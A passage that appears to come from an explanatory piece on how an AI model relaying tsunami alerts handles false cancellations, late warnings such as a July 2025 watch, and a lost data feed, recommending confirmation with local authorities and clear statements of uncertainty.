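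A false cancellation is more dangerous. If the centre had sent one by mistake at 3:23 pm, the message would have passed the checks of source and time. The assistant should give an all-clear only when the centre and the local authorities agree. If they don't, it should explain the disagreement and tell people to stay out of the evacuation zone. Some people would wait longer than necessary after a genuine cancellation. Beaty recommends that authorities announce the all-clear as deliberately as the warning, which could shorten the delay.

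A late warning is the hardest case because nothing has triggered the emergency rules yet. In July 2025 the centre issued its watch eight minutes after the earthquake. The delay did no harm in Hawaii, where the tsunami arrived almost six hours after the earthquake, but a wave could reach a coast near the source much sooner. If someone there asks whether a tsunami is coming, the assistant must not treat the lack of a warning as proof of safety. It should say that it has found no official warning yet and repeat the standing local advice, which may be to go to high ground after strong shaking without waiting for an alert.

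The assistant could also lose its connection to the feed. It should then give the last known status and its time, and tell users that it can't check for updates. After 24 hours without a cancellation, staff should phone the centre before ending the emergency rules, because a broken connection can look like a lack of new messages.
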